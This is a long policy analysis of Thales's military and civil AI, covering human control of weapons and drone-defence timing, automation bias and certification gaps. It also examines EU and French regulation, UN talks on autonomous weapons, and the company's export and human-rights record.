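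Thales (2024) wrote that it designs and qualifies AI systems under safety and security constraints matched to how critical they are, how autonomously they act and how far they can adapt. On this view, an assistant that drafts reports can enter service sooner than a detector in a fighter jet, which needs more checking.

The timing of the products fits this. Thales was announcing the TALIOS detector in March 2024, and in June 2026 the detector was still waiting for the aircraft's next standard. HexaForce went from a NATO exercise to a commercial launch in about three months, with trials still under way. But the Rafale's schedule may explain the long wait for TALIOS just as well as caution about AI does. HexaForce also proposes targets, so it is more than a drafting assistant. Command-post software does not have to go through an aircraft's approval process, even when its mistakes could be just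 as serious.

The company's most detailed answer is in Thales's *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle* (2026), a paper whose contributors include Juliette Mattioli and the red team's Katarzyna Kapusta. They argue that the war in Ukraine changes too fast for the old arrangement, in which an army requests a change and a factory modifies the model and delivers a new version. Thales proposes to build the tools for updating models into the command system, at home or close to the fighting. Four people would share the work: a data scientist to prepare the data, a cybersecurity expert to look for poisoned examples, a modeller to train the model, and an experienced user to judge how well it performs.

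This could make some checks better as well as faster, because soldiers near the front are the first to see a new kind of camouflage. But none of the four has the job of refusing an update on behalf of someone outside the team. The paper says the defence ministry's accreditation, its formal acceptance of an information system's remaining risks, will "necessarily" have to adapt to such updates, but does not say what the ministry should require before an updated model goes back into use.

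Thales is also trying to make models better at signalling when an input is unlike their training data. It gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an elephant. The network's last step divides a total score of 1 among the answers it was trained on, so it might report a cat with a confidence of 0.8 and a dog with 0.2, when both should be zero. Thales is working on a score based on the distance between a new input and the training data, including for cases where the people calculating the score do not have that data. A system might use such a score to warn a crew that a marked vehicle is unfamiliar.

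The paper's commercial reason for this work is that users will reject AI that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. That should hold for errors people notice. Crews will soon stop using a pod that keeps marking farm trailers as tanks, and Thales will hear about it. But they may trust a pod that misses one tank in five for much longer, because they see only the four it found.

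## Who decides when Thales's AI helps to find or engage a target?

Thales's rule is that AI supports human decisions and people keep control of it. In its 2024 position paper, Thales says it defines each use of AI with the customer so that people can control the system before it operates and, "when necessary", while it operates. A crew still makes the final decision, at least formally, even if it has stopped checking its pod's marks.

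"When necessary" is ambiguous. It could mean that a person can step in whenever something goes wrong, or that Thales and its customer decide in advance which systems need someone watching. Elsewhere in the paper, Thales allows AI to take over part of a critical function "under controlled conditions" and accepts that some decisions have to be made faster than a person can analyse the situation. Its example is emergency braking in an autonomous car, which isn't expected to ask its passenger's permission first.

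Braking is a favourable example because a car that brakes for a shadow usually just jolts its passengers, while an interceptor's hit cannot be undone. The passenger also gets most of the benefit of the brakes and runs much of the risk, whereas a weapon's mistake can harm someone who never agreed to its use. The comparison works best when a missile is heading for a frigate, because the missile carries nobody and the crew may die if nothing stops it. It works badly when a radar has mistaken an airliner for a missile. Thales bases the exception on time alone and sets no limit on what the system may act against.

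Thales also writes that when AI assists a decision, people keep control over the actions and "bear full responsibility for them". Whether it is fair to hold them fully responsible depends on how much time they had to decide and what they could see.

### The autonomy and adaptability scales

Thales uses one scale for how much a system does by itself and another for how much it changes in service. The autonomy scale was originally for cars, and Thales attributes it to the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. Thales proposed the adaptability scale itself.

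| Level | Autonomy (car) | Adaptability in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May warn the driver but does not affect the driving | Responds to the same input in the same way, or with the same odds, throughout its service |
| 1 | Does simple things such as holding a speed; the driver's action takes precedence | Chooses among known outputs, and learning can change which one it gives |
| 2 | Parks or does similar manoeuvres on request; the driver must be able to take over at any time | Chooses among known outputs by chance, and learning can change the odds |
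| 3 | Does most manoeuvres on request, under conditions the driver cannot change | Generates new outputs or alters its own structure |
| 4 | Does all manoeuvres without supervision | |

A tank recogniser at adaptability level 0 gives the same answer to the same picture on its first day and its hundredth. At level 1, it might learn in service to label a picture "tank" that it used to label "lorry". At level 3, it might create a category that engineers had not defined. Thales also separates systems that learn while they work from those that change only between missions. Engineers can test and requalify systems that change between missions before returning them to service. A recogniser that engineers retrain overnight on camouflaged tanks could therefore stay at level 0 in flight.

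Thales gives no autonomy or adaptability levels for the products in its June catalogue, so any placement is an inference. The TALIOS detector marks objects, and the pilot "holds the final decision to open fire", which corresponds to autonomy level 0. If the detector's network stays fixed during a flight, its adaptability is also level 0.

The air-defence optimisers are harder to place on the autonomy scale. According to the catalogue, they can assist operators or help to run a system "in an autonomous mode". When assisting, they are near the bottom of the scale. In autonomous mode they could be at level 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone supervises them. Thales does not say in the catalogue whether that mode includes firing.

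It compares the optimisers to a chameleon because they change tactics in real time. This does not require high adaptability. A level 0 system can do it, because level 0 only requires that the same situation always produces the same plan, or the same odds of each plan. A new situation may still produce a plan nobody has seen before, so a low adaptability rating does not mean an operator can predict what the system will do.

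The car scale ranks how much of the driving the car does, but a weapon system performs several functions with very different consequences. An optimiser might point radars without supervision while a person approves every launch. A single level for the whole system would hide that difference, so a customer should ask for a level for each function.

Thales reasons that a driver controls the level of autonomy because the driver can always switch the autonomous functions on or off, and it applies the same framework to all critical systems. But a driver who switches off the automation can still drive, while an operator who switches off an air-defence optimiser during an attack has to match launchers to missiles by hand, with hundreds of thousands of possible plans. The operator therefore has a real choice about using the optimiser before an attack, but very little choice during one.

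### Approval, veto and overall command

The phrase "human control" covers three ways of controlling a weapon system. With approval, the system proposes an action and waits until someone agrees. With a veto, the system acts unless someone stops it in time. With overall command, someone sets the area, the period and the permitted targets beforehand, and the system chooses actions within those limits.

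Thales describes the TALIOS detector in terms of approval, but describes its teams of drones and robots in terms closer to overall command. When the force has to reorganise, the machines make "decentralized" decisions, but only within the rules and missions that command has defined.

### A drone swarm, second by second

Thales points out in the catalogue that a drone 2,000 metres away, flying at 20 metres a second, arrives in 100 seconds. The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose the defence system takes 10 seconds to detect the drone, classify it and propose an interception. The interceptor has to launch before the drone comes within 500 metres, which happens after 75 seconds, so the operator has 65 seconds to decide. Looking at the camera image, checking that the object isn't a police drone and approving the launch takes 8 seconds.

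| Drones arriving together | Time per drone | What one operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 seconds | Look, ask a colleague and look again |
| 8 | 8 seconds | Check each drone once |
| 20 | 3 seconds | Check eight, or glance at all of them |
| 40 | Under 2 seconds | Check eight, or approve the whole group at once |

An operator can properly examine at most eight drones, so approval beyond that number is nominal. If the operator presses the approval button 20 times, the log still records 20 human decisions.

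Three operators could check 20 drones, because the checks take 160 seconds in total and the operators have 195 seconds between them. At a faster 60 metres a second, the drones come within 500 metres after 25 seconds, which leaves each operator 15 seconds for checking, enough for one drone.

If the system takes 2 seconds instead of 10, the operator can check only nine drones instead of eight. Any larger gain has to come mostly from the operator spending less time looking at each drone. If that time fell from 8 seconds to 1.6, a cut by the same factor of five that Thales claims for PARADE's decision loop, one person could approve 45 drones. Only a trial could show whether that person would notice the police drone among them.

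An operator has to examine an object as carefully to veto a shot as to approve one, but the results differ when time runs out. If 20 drones arrive and the operator has time to check only eight, a system that needs approval lets the other 12 through, while a system that fires unless vetoed shoots at all 12, even if one belongs to the police. Choosing a veto means accepting some mistaken shots to avoid hits on the defended site. That is probably right for a warship far out at sea and wrong over a full stadium. In either case, designers and commanders make the choice in advance.

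Operators could also review only the doubtful cases. If the system classifies 16 of the 20 drones with high confidence, the operator has about 16 seconds for each of the other four. But this depends on the system having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong, and a network that is 80% confident that an elephant is a cat would not flag the image for review.

With overall command, the important decision can come hours before an engagement. Before a match, a commander might allow the system to engage only small objects that fly towards the stadium inside closed airspace, and order the police to keep their own drones out. In its newer Charter, Thales promises a prior risk analysis for systems too fast for anyone to step in, and this kind of advance decision seems to be its purpose. It is better than asking an operator to approve a launch every 1.6 seconds, because the person deciding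 has time to think. But like an operational design domain, it depends on foresight, and the commander may not have thought of a hobbyist's drone drifting in from a nearby park.

### When people stop checking

Even with enough time, people tend to check a machine less as it proves reliable, which researchers call automation bias. Thales discusses this in its web article on trustworthy AI, using the example of nuclear power plant maintenance, where it supplies AI tools to help staff at the French electricity utility EDF. In the article, Delavallade says that "over time, people tend to check the machine's recommendations less and less". The article also raises the question of whether the person could still take back control if the tool made a mistake or met an unusual situation. Thales says it takes the problem into account in its designs but does not describe how. The article reports no trial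 that measured how quickly checking declines or how many errors get through as a result.

A better detector can make the crew and the machine worse as a team. Suppose seven of every 100 marks are wrong, and a wary crew checks every mark and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, so an average of 0.7 get through. After an upgrade, only two marks in 100 are wrong, but the crew has relaxed and checks one mark in ten. An average of 1.8 wrong marks now get through, although tests of the detector alone would show a large improvement.

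A crew can also stop looking where the detector has marked nothing. If the detector misses eight tanks in 100, a crew that searches the whole image may find several of them, but a crew that checks only the marks will find none. A display that shows the plain image first makes the crew form its own view before it sees the marks.

Thales could measure both effects, and it already has most of what it needs, because it designed the TALIOS display using its own simulators and studies with military crews. Engineers could plant false marks and unmarked tanks in simulated flights and count how many the crews catch after one, ten and fifty hours. They would need to compare the results with those of crews working without the detector, and repeat the test with less time per decision, because a pilot has seconds to decide where a maintenance planner has hours. The catalogue's account of TALIOS includes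 no such result. Without one, a customer who reads that the pilot makes the final decision knows who has the authority to fire, but not how often that person corrects the machine.

### What Thales has said about autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target, and an autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI.

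In October 2017, before Thales had a slogan for its AI, its chief executive wrote about autonomous weapons in *Artificial Intelligence* (Caine, 2017). Elon Musk and more than 100 other entrepreneurs had already warned the UN about "killer robots", and Caine called the debate over moral and political limits legitimate. He wanted the UN talks on a legal framework to continue and called for a moral and political response to what he saw as a legal vacuum. He thought people should be able to act consciously "at every decisive moment", but he also described engaging in combat as a political decision that depends on whether people "want to delegate that responsibility to a machine". He thus left delegation to politicians and did not say in the article which weapons Thales would refuse to build.

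He returned to the subject at a Thales media day on 24 January 2019 (Thales, 2019; Computable, 2019, gives the 25th). The Dutch trade magazine Computable reports that he considered it essential for people to be central wherever lives are at stake. He said Thales would write its own rules that year for AI in such situations, because legislation was coming too slowly. He briefly mentioned killer robots and argued that ethical values, explainability and certification could prevent them. However, a certified weapon with explainable targeting could still choose its targets by itself.

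Since then, Thales has loosened its wording on human control. At cortAIx's launch, it promised that users decide "at all times". Within eight months, it had changed this to "when necessary" and added the emergency-braking exception. In 2025, it dropped the Charter's sentence about not replacing people.

In one of the newer agreements, Thales and Dassault Aviation call the AI "controlled and supervised", though its functions include decision-making. Éric Papin of Naval Group wants AI to help neutralise threats such as drone swarms as well as identify them, according to LeMagIT. The French navy's close-range defences will include jammers and a turret that fires Thales-made rockets. Papin didn't say who would approve each shot.

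The change in wording doesn't necessarily mean that Thales's products have changed. Thales sells air defence, and may have noticed that "at all times" was never a realistic promise. The later text is more useful to a customer because it includes the exception, but Thales doesn't say how far that exception extends.

### The French line and the talks in Geneva

The French state, Thales's largest shareholder, also sets the rules that matter most here. In April 2019 the French armed forces minister promised that "Terminator" would not parade on the Champs-Élysées on Bastille Day, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). French policy distinguishes two kinds of lethal weapon, known by their French initials. SALA are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without sufficient human intervention, while SALIA contain autonomous functions but remain under effective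 human control. According to a report from the École de guerre économique, a French business school, France rejects SALA and allows SALIA under strict conditions, a position that the Defence Ethics Committee consolidated in a 2021 opinion.

The line depends on the words "sufficient" and "effective". With three drones, the operator in the example above has effective control by any ordinary standard. With 40, the same operator, using the same equipment under the same rules, approves launches without examining most of the targets. In practice, the weapon has moved from SALIA towards SALA during the attack without any change to its software. For the line to restrain anything, France needs to state how much time and information the operator must have, or how many targets one person may approve.

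France has been more willing to endorse principles than to negotiate a treaty. In an earlier written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued against immediately opening negotiations on a ban, partly because no international definition existed. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, France and about thirty other countries signed a declaration on human control of weapons that use AI. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing party La France insoumise describes the declaration as a commitment never to use SALA.

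The campaign group Stop Killer Robots saw a contradiction in this long before the summit. In one of its press releases, Tony Fortin of the Observatoire des armements, a French organisation that monitors the arms trade, said that France rejected killer robots while funding weapons over which people had less and less control. His example was Man Machine Teaming, a Dassault and Thales programme that aimed to give machines "more autonomy and artificial intelligence". France can answer that SALIA are meant to have more autonomy, but this is convincing only if someone outside the programme can check what human control remains.

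The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and also covers mines and blinding lasers. Member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not call for negotiations. A group of government experts now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

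About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Belgium but not France, had formally proposed opening negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

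At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically limits what Thales may build in this field. The laws of war still apply, so an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the products in Thales's catalogue. In its submission to the UN, France notes that military AI also includes decision support, intelligence and logistics. HexaForce leaves the choice of targets to operators, but it still affects human control. If one post reviewed every target around the clock, Thales's goal of a tenfold rise in volume would cut the time for each from about 14 minutes to 86 seconds. An army can add reviewers, but it would lose some of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

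### The case for speed and the case against it

Speed matters most in high-intensity combat, which *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (Lambert, 2022) describes as involving very large numbers of connected devices that exchange data at high frequency, may move very fast and can act in several places at once. Dominique Lambert is a Belgian academic associated with the French army's research centre, but the paper does not represent the army's official position.

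The military argument against approving each shot is that it limits how many drones a defender can stop. In the example the limit is eight, so an attacker who works this out will send nine. The ninth may hit civilians, so insisting on approval also leads to deaths, and the attacker decides how often. Human operators also get tired and distracted, and Thales often points out that its software does not.

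The critics' best argument concerns the judgement a person makes before a weapon fires. A recogniser can correctly label a tank that has a bus full of children behind it. Whether an attack would be lawful depends on the military value of destroying the tank at that moment and on how many people are in the bus. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that users cannot reliably predict or limit what autonomous weapons will do. It may also be unclear who should be held responsible if a strike goes wrong.

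Critics also worry that the exceptions will grow. The Dutch peace organisation PAX surveyed 50 arms producers for its report *Slippery Slope* and found some developing more autonomous weapons while others promised never to remove human control. Each step can look reasonable. An army might let the system fire first at missiles, then at drones, then at the drones' launch truck and its driver.

The two sides disagree less about missile defence than the slogans suggest. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, and the ICRC takes a similar position. Under such rules, a state could still let a frigate's defences fire automatically at an incoming missile, within limits. The argument from speed is also strongest there, because the missile leaves little time to decide. It is much weaker for a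 tank parked under trees, which a crew can usually come back to. A rocket launcher that fires and drives off within minutes is somewhere in between.

Thales and the campaign disagree more about what counts as control. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN talks that, for the campaign, requiring meaningful human control and banning autonomous weapons were the same thing, provided that the control was "truly meaningful". Thales also promises human control, but an operator who approves 40 launches in a minute would satisfy its rule as written, and the campaign would still consider that system an autonomous weapon.

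Thales could narrow the gap without waiting for the experts in Geneva. It could limit its emergency-braking exception so that the system may act without approval only against objects with nobody aboard, and it could publish the minimum time per target that its displays are designed to give an operator. The first step would probably be easy for Thales to accept in missile and drone defence. The second would be harder, because in a large enough attack the customer would have to choose between adding operators and letting some of the drones through.

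## Who checks Thales's claims, and does "ethical" cover the customer?

If Thales published the minimum time per target that its displays allow, an army could test the displays against that figure. The public would have to rely on someone with access to the equipment, and who has that access depends on whether the product is civil or military.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets duties for makers and users of AI according to the risk a system poses. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Thales notes beside its web article on trustworthy AI. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

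Two Thales products that recognise things in images can therefore face very different rules. Where the Act permits a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist, its maker will have to keep technical records and show them to the authorities on request, once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The Act places no such duty on the maker of a tank detector for a fighter jet.

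Some products are not exclusively for defence. The PARADE counter-drone system can protect an air base, but it can also protect a football match, which is closer to police work. The second use probably brings PARADE within the Act, although the strictest duties apply only to listed uses, and spotting drones may not be one of them.

Thomas Delavallade says that Thales already designs for complete traceability, "even though defence applications are not currently subject to these regulatory requirements". Its engineers need traceability records themselves to find out why a detector failed. But because Thales keeps these records by choice, it can shorten them or decline to show them.

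The Digital Ethics Charter has a similar weakness. In its June paper, Thales calls the Charter "a public statement" of its commitment and applies it to all its products, including military ones. A public statement gives citizens little to enforce. A customer can make a commitment enforceable by writing it into the contract. Otherwise the customer relies on a text that Thales can rewrite, as it did in October 2025.

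Dassault and Thales say their joint work on AI for air combat follows European rules, including the AI Act, according to Defense and Munitions. The Act does not cover combat aircraft, so this can only be a voluntary promise, and it does not specify which articles they mean to follow.

The "auditability" principle, one of 23 in the June paper, would give outsiders more information. Under that heading, Thales quotes the European Commission's expert group, which wrote that evaluation by internal and external auditors, and access to their reports, can make a technology more trustworthy. The June product catalogue includes no auditors' report on a defence system.

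### Civil aviation has an outside authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which neither builds nor buys aircraft, has to certify a new system before it can go into an airliner, even if the airline has approved it. EASA is reluctant, according to Thales itself, to allow AI in the most critical functions, so no test result would get a neural network into an airliner's flight controls today.

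EASA has also published the final report of a two-year research project on how to approve machine learning, carried out for the agency by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

The industry still lacks an agreed way to show that a learned component is safe enough to certify. A planned standard, ED-324, should provide one. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with the American engineering association SAE International. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground equipment. Fateh Kaakai of Thales co-chairs the working group with Sandrine Serres of Airbus.

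ED-324 is late. In slides for a US aviation regulator's meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a draft due on 31 December 2026. Three companion reports should follow by mid-2027, including one on the problems ED-324 leaves unsolved for reinforcement learning. Those problems affect systems trained by trial and error, such as software that directs a group of search drones.

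In the web article on its engineering paper, Thales imagines a family about to board an aircraft with a sign reading "AI inside". Kaakai says they can board because "a framework is in place that guarantees the safe integration of AI". But the standard at the centre of that framework is still a draft, and it will have no legal force until regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules. For now, a better reason to board is that EASA keeps AI out of the functions whose failure would bring the aircraft down.

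A Thales employee helps to lead the writing of a standard that regulators may apply to Thales's products. Manufacturers know most about how their equipment fails, and the process has some safeguards against self-interest. EASA and the US regulator take part in the group, and EASA can refuse to rely on the finished standard. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that non-members could register and comment on the draft in August and September 2025.

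Thales also treats a customer's choice as evidence. Singapore has selected NexGen, a Thales air traffic management system that uses AI to organise arrivals and departures. In the web article, Thales argues that an air traffic authority would adopt AI only if it came with strong guarantees of safety. The choice does suggest that a demanding buyer was satisfied, but an outsider would need Singapore's evaluation to learn why.

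### Who accepts a French military system?

In French defence, the DGA does much of what EASA and an airline do separately in civil aviation. It orders equipment for the armed forces, tests it or supervises the tests, and declares it qualified. The DGA is part of the French state, which is also Thales's largest shareholder.

The DGA still has a strong reason to look for missed tanks, because French crews may die if a pod fails to detect them. Its 2023 challenge exposed weaknesses in a model it had trained itself. It has less reason to look for false detections that endanger people in another country. EASA represents passengers, who have no part in buying an aircraft, but nobody in the sale of a targeting pod represents the driver of a bus that the detector marks as a tank.

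The nearest thing to a check on Thales's claims is a legal review. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires France, as a party, to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. France carries out that review itself and does not have to publish it.

The evidence the DGA requires for a learned component is harder to determine. Thales gives no thresholds for its four prerequisites for qualification. It also proposes that engineers report trade-offs between safety and mission to military command, which suggests that it considers the required amount of evidence negotiable.

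Thales is also working on common standards in a group called the CTND, under the authority of the DGA and AMIAD. Thales says the aim is to speed up the deployment of AI in French military systems. A standard can legitimately do that by specifying in advance how much evidence engineers need. But a group set up to accelerate deployment may find it difficult to conclude, as EASA has, that AI should not be used for some functions for now.

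The main European text is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which Thales and AMIAD helped write. EU defence ministries approved the 106-page document in December 2024, giving it some political weight, and the agency published it in May 2025. It has a chapter on law, but as a white paper it recommends good practice and does not oblige a ministry to reject a system that falls short.

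| Rule or body | Does it bind a Thales defence product? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if the product is exclusively military | The law |
| EASA | No, its certification is for civil aviation | Its rules and some of its research |
| ED-324 | No, it is unfinished | The draft was open to comment in 2025 |
| DGA qualification | Yes, for equipment the French forces buy | No test results that Thales cites |
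| CTND | Only if the DGA writes its standards into contracts | Its aim, as Thales describes it |
| European Defence Agency white paper | No | The full text |
| Thales's Digital Ethics Charter | Only if a contract includes it | The full text |

The only binding check on the military side is therefore the one outsiders can see least. The DGA could publish details of its method, such as how many independent test images it requires or whether its testers use pictures the supplier has never had, without exposing a detector's weak points.

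### Does "ethical" cover the buyer?

These checks concern the product, and a product that passes all of them can still go to an army that bombs markets.

In the June paper, Thales defines "ethical" as complying with regulations and standards and promoting non-discrimination and equality. None of the Charter's ten commitments concerns the choice of customer. In the same paper, Thales makes designers responsible for defining a system's limits and possible uses, and users responsible for the conditions in which they use it.

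Suppose two armies buy the same tank recogniser. The first sets it to mark only clear cases and has a crew check each mark. The second lowers the threshold until the recogniser marks 97 tanks and 40 buses, and fires at everything marked. Both armies bought a product with the same explanations, the same resistance to attack and the same compliance with the law on the day of sale. The proportionality principle that Thales takes from UNESCO could make a buyer's conduct relevant, but Thales does not say that its sales staff apply it to customers.

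Its human-rights reporting has the same limit. Thales' *Droits humains et gestion des conditions de travail* (2026) reports no violation of its commitments and no conviction between 2023 and 2025. It also reports no serious incident through the company's internal alert system. A footnote defines such incidents with examples like forced labour, child labour and denial of trade-union rights, so the use of Thales equipment to strike a school would not be counted.

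In the same fact sheet, Thales says it pays particular attention to the UN's Guiding Principles on business and human rights. Amnesty International (2019) argues that these principles also require a defence company to address risks from the actual or potential use of its weapons after delivery, especially when the buyer is fighting a war. If Amnesty is right, Thales reports on only part of what the principles cover, though it says it supports them.

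Thales (2025) told journalists who had asked about goods passing through Turkey that it checks trading partners against international sanctions lists, verifies the destination and end use of its avionics before any export, and systematically forbids re-export to Russia and Belarus in its contracts. These measures are meant to keep equipment from reaching the wrong owner, and they do not show what Thales does when a lawful owner uses the equipment unlawfully.

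### What Thales means by "exportable"

Thales has published an article and a position paper on exporting military AI, but both are about keeping a model from giving away the seller's secrets, not about whether "ethical" covers the customer. In the article, *AI in Defence*, Thales's vice-president for strategy and marketing, Gabriel Rangoni, says that France and other exporting countries are cautious about these technologies because of "the risks surrounding data". A buyer might reverse-engineer a model and infer what its maker trained it on, much as the red team did in the DGA's challenge. Patrice Caine made a similar point in McKinsey's *Innovation at Thales*, where he called exportability a challenge for systems trained on operational data. The position paper offers a technical framework for reconciling exports with sovereignty.

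Thales's *Trusted, Sovereign AI* (2026) proposes AI that a state can have "designed, deployed and audited under national authority". A web article of the same title lists export restrictions by the state that owns a technology among the risks of depending on foreign AI. Such restrictions could let a supplier's government cut off a buyer's weapon in the middle of a war, but they may also be the only means anyone outside the buyer's government has to protect civilians endangered by its forces.

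There is a serious argument for leaving these decisions to governments, because ministers answer to voters and have intelligence about buyers that a company lacks. Few people would want Thales's board to decide which side of a war deserves air defence. CNCDH (2025), the national human-rights commission, says the French licensing system is long established and has a reputation for robustness. It also found a series of gaps in how France applies its obligations, and wrote that the arms industry's "structural opacity" limits outside control.

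The argument from the state's role is weaker for AI than for a shell. Once a shell has left the factory, its maker has little to do with it. Thales wants to sell AI as a service that it keeps monitoring and retraining. A company that receives an army's images to improve a detector may learn what the army is shooting at. Sovereign AI avoids that problem by giving the buyer control of the data and the audits, but then there may be nobody outside the buying state who is able to object.

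### The Yemen complaint

A French court may yet have to decide how far a manufacturer's responsibility extends. On 2 June 2022 the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights, the Berlin-based European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and the French group Sherpa filed a criminal complaint in Paris against Thales, Dassault Aviation and the missile maker MBDA France. They accuse the companies of possible complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity through sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led a coalition bombing campaign in Yemen from 2015. ECCHR says the coalition used Thales tracking systems.

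They argue that a company becomes an accomplice if it keeps exporting while knowing that its weapons could be used to commit crimes. ECCHR's *Aiding and abetting war crimes in Yemen* (2022) also quotes Aymeric Elluin of Amnesty International France, who says that arms makers tend to hide behind export licences, which do not absolve them. A licence shows that the state approved the sale, but it is for the judges to decide whether it protects a company that had since read reports of bombed hospitals.

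Thales asked a news agency to send its questions by email and did not immediately respond, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rights groups accuse French arms makers of war crimes complicity in Yemen*.

The French complaint was still pending in May 2026. ECCHR's *ICC rejects request to open examination into complicity of Rheinmetall* (2026) reports that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court declined, after more than six years, a related request for an investigation covering 26 airstrikes and several European arms companies. The prosecutor gave no specific legal reasons, so the decision neither supports nor refutes the allegations. Cases in Italy and Britain ended without a finding of liability, although one of the campaigners says the judge who closed the Italian case acknowledged a violation of the Arms Trade Treaty.

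The groups also asked for customs records on French exports to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the Emirates, and in July 2024 the administrative court in Montreuil refused. Disclose's *French arms used in Yemen* (2024) says the judge relied on national defence secrets, diplomatic secrets, trade secrets and the professional secrecy of customs officers, and did not consider releasing redacted copies. The applicants, including the investigative news organisation Disclose, announced an appeal.

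The groups' summaries do not mention AI, and much of the alleged conduct predates cortAIx. The case is still relevant to the unit because one of its teams is in the Emirates.

### How Thales answers

Thales has responded more fully to other allegations. In March 2025 Disclose reported on 12 invoices, dated 2018 to 2023, for about €2 million of equipment that Thales sold to two Israeli companies for Heron TP and Hermes drones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/ OPT* (2025) reproduces part of the investigation, though its headline wrongly calls Thales majority state-owned. Thales confirmed selling components to "Israeli entities", and said that these communication systems were "not lethal" and that the French authorities had authorised the exports. It did not say whether the Israeli military had used them.

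Disclose replies that the drones, which can kill, need transponders and collision-avoidance radars to operate. The invoices show sales, but not that Thales parts flew on any particular strike. "Not lethal" accurately describes a transponder, but it would equally describe a tank recogniser, or HexaForce when it proposes a thousand targets a day. If that were the test, hardly any AI that Thales makes would raise a question about its buyers.

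In 2021, campaigners alleged that Thales radar equipment had reached Myanmar through an Indian partner. According to ACAT-France's *Note de plaidoyer Thales*, Thales answered that it took no part, direct or indirect, in exports of controlled technology or war material to Myanmar through the Indian companies concerned, and that it broke no rules. When rights researchers asked about surveillance technology and border control, Thales pointed to its due-diligence plan and to its nearly twenty years as a signatory of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies.

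These answers fit a company that defines ethics as following the rules. Some would also be strong defences if the facts are as Thales describes them. Thales does not say in any of them whether it has ever refused a sale that the French state would have allowed.

A lawsuit against MBDA may bring a legal answer sooner. A French law of 2017 gives large companies a "duty of vigilance" to prevent serious human-rights abuses connected with their business. In November 2026 three associations and an Airbus shareholder sued MBDA over wing kits that its American subsidiary sold to Boeing for bombs used in Gaza, according to Boursorama's *MBDA assigné en justice pour défaut de "vigilance" quant à Gaza*. MBDA had already replied that its duty covers its suppliers and not what customers do with its products. In June the same chamber of the Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to include indirect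 emissions in its climate plan. If the judges also look beyond MBDA's supply chain, Thales would probably have to address its customers' conduct in its own vigilance plan.

### What an outsider can check today

Outsiders can check Thales's claims about its documents and its role in writing standards. They can compare the two editions of the Charter, trace the borrowed principles to their sources, confirm on EUROCAE's website that Kaakai chairs the ED-324 group, and see whether the standard appears on time. A university laboratory could also try the red team's 2023 attacks on its own model, because the photographs are public and the team described its methods.

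Only a buyer can check Thales's claims about its military products. An army could hide its own vehicles under branches, fly a TALIOS pod over them before signing a contract, and count how many it missed. It could also test Delavallade's promise of traceability by asking Thales for the training record behind a target the pod marked wrongly. Journalists and voters cannot run either test, and an army that did would have little reason to tell them the results.

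Claims about customers are the hardest to check. Thales says it verifies the end use of its avionics, but an outsider would need the company's own files to confirm this. It also says France approved its sales to Israel, which an outsider would need the licences to confirm. Customs records would at least show what France had shipped, but the Montreuil court refused to open those the three organisations requested.

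## How far does the definition reach beyond robustness and validation?

Even with access to every Thales file, an outsider could check a product only against what the company's doctrine requires. Much of the doctrine covers robustness and validation, which engineers were checking long before radars used neural networks. Thales adds explanation, traceability, human oversight, legal compliance and low energy use. It has working methods for some of these but has written little more than a sentence about others.

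### Which additions have a method?

Thales has worked since 2012 on explaining decisions that involve several conflicting criteria. One of its tools for this is MYRIAD. *Artificial Intelligence for command and control centers* (2026), the English edition of Thales's command-post paper, gives the example of a commander who can either keep two drones in reserve or finish a mission 30 minutes sooner.

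Suppose an expert gives speed 60% of the weight and the reserve 40%. Sending every drone might score 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for reserve, for a weighted total of 0.58. Holding two back might score 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 0.62. The tool then recommends holding two back, and its explanation is that the larger reserve adds 0.28 while the slower mission subtracts 0.24. MYRIAD's models also represent interactions between criteria, so the real calculation is more complex, but the explanation still comes from the calculation that produced the recommendation. Thales used the tool to plan drone missions at REPMUS 24, a naval exercise with uncrewed vehicles.

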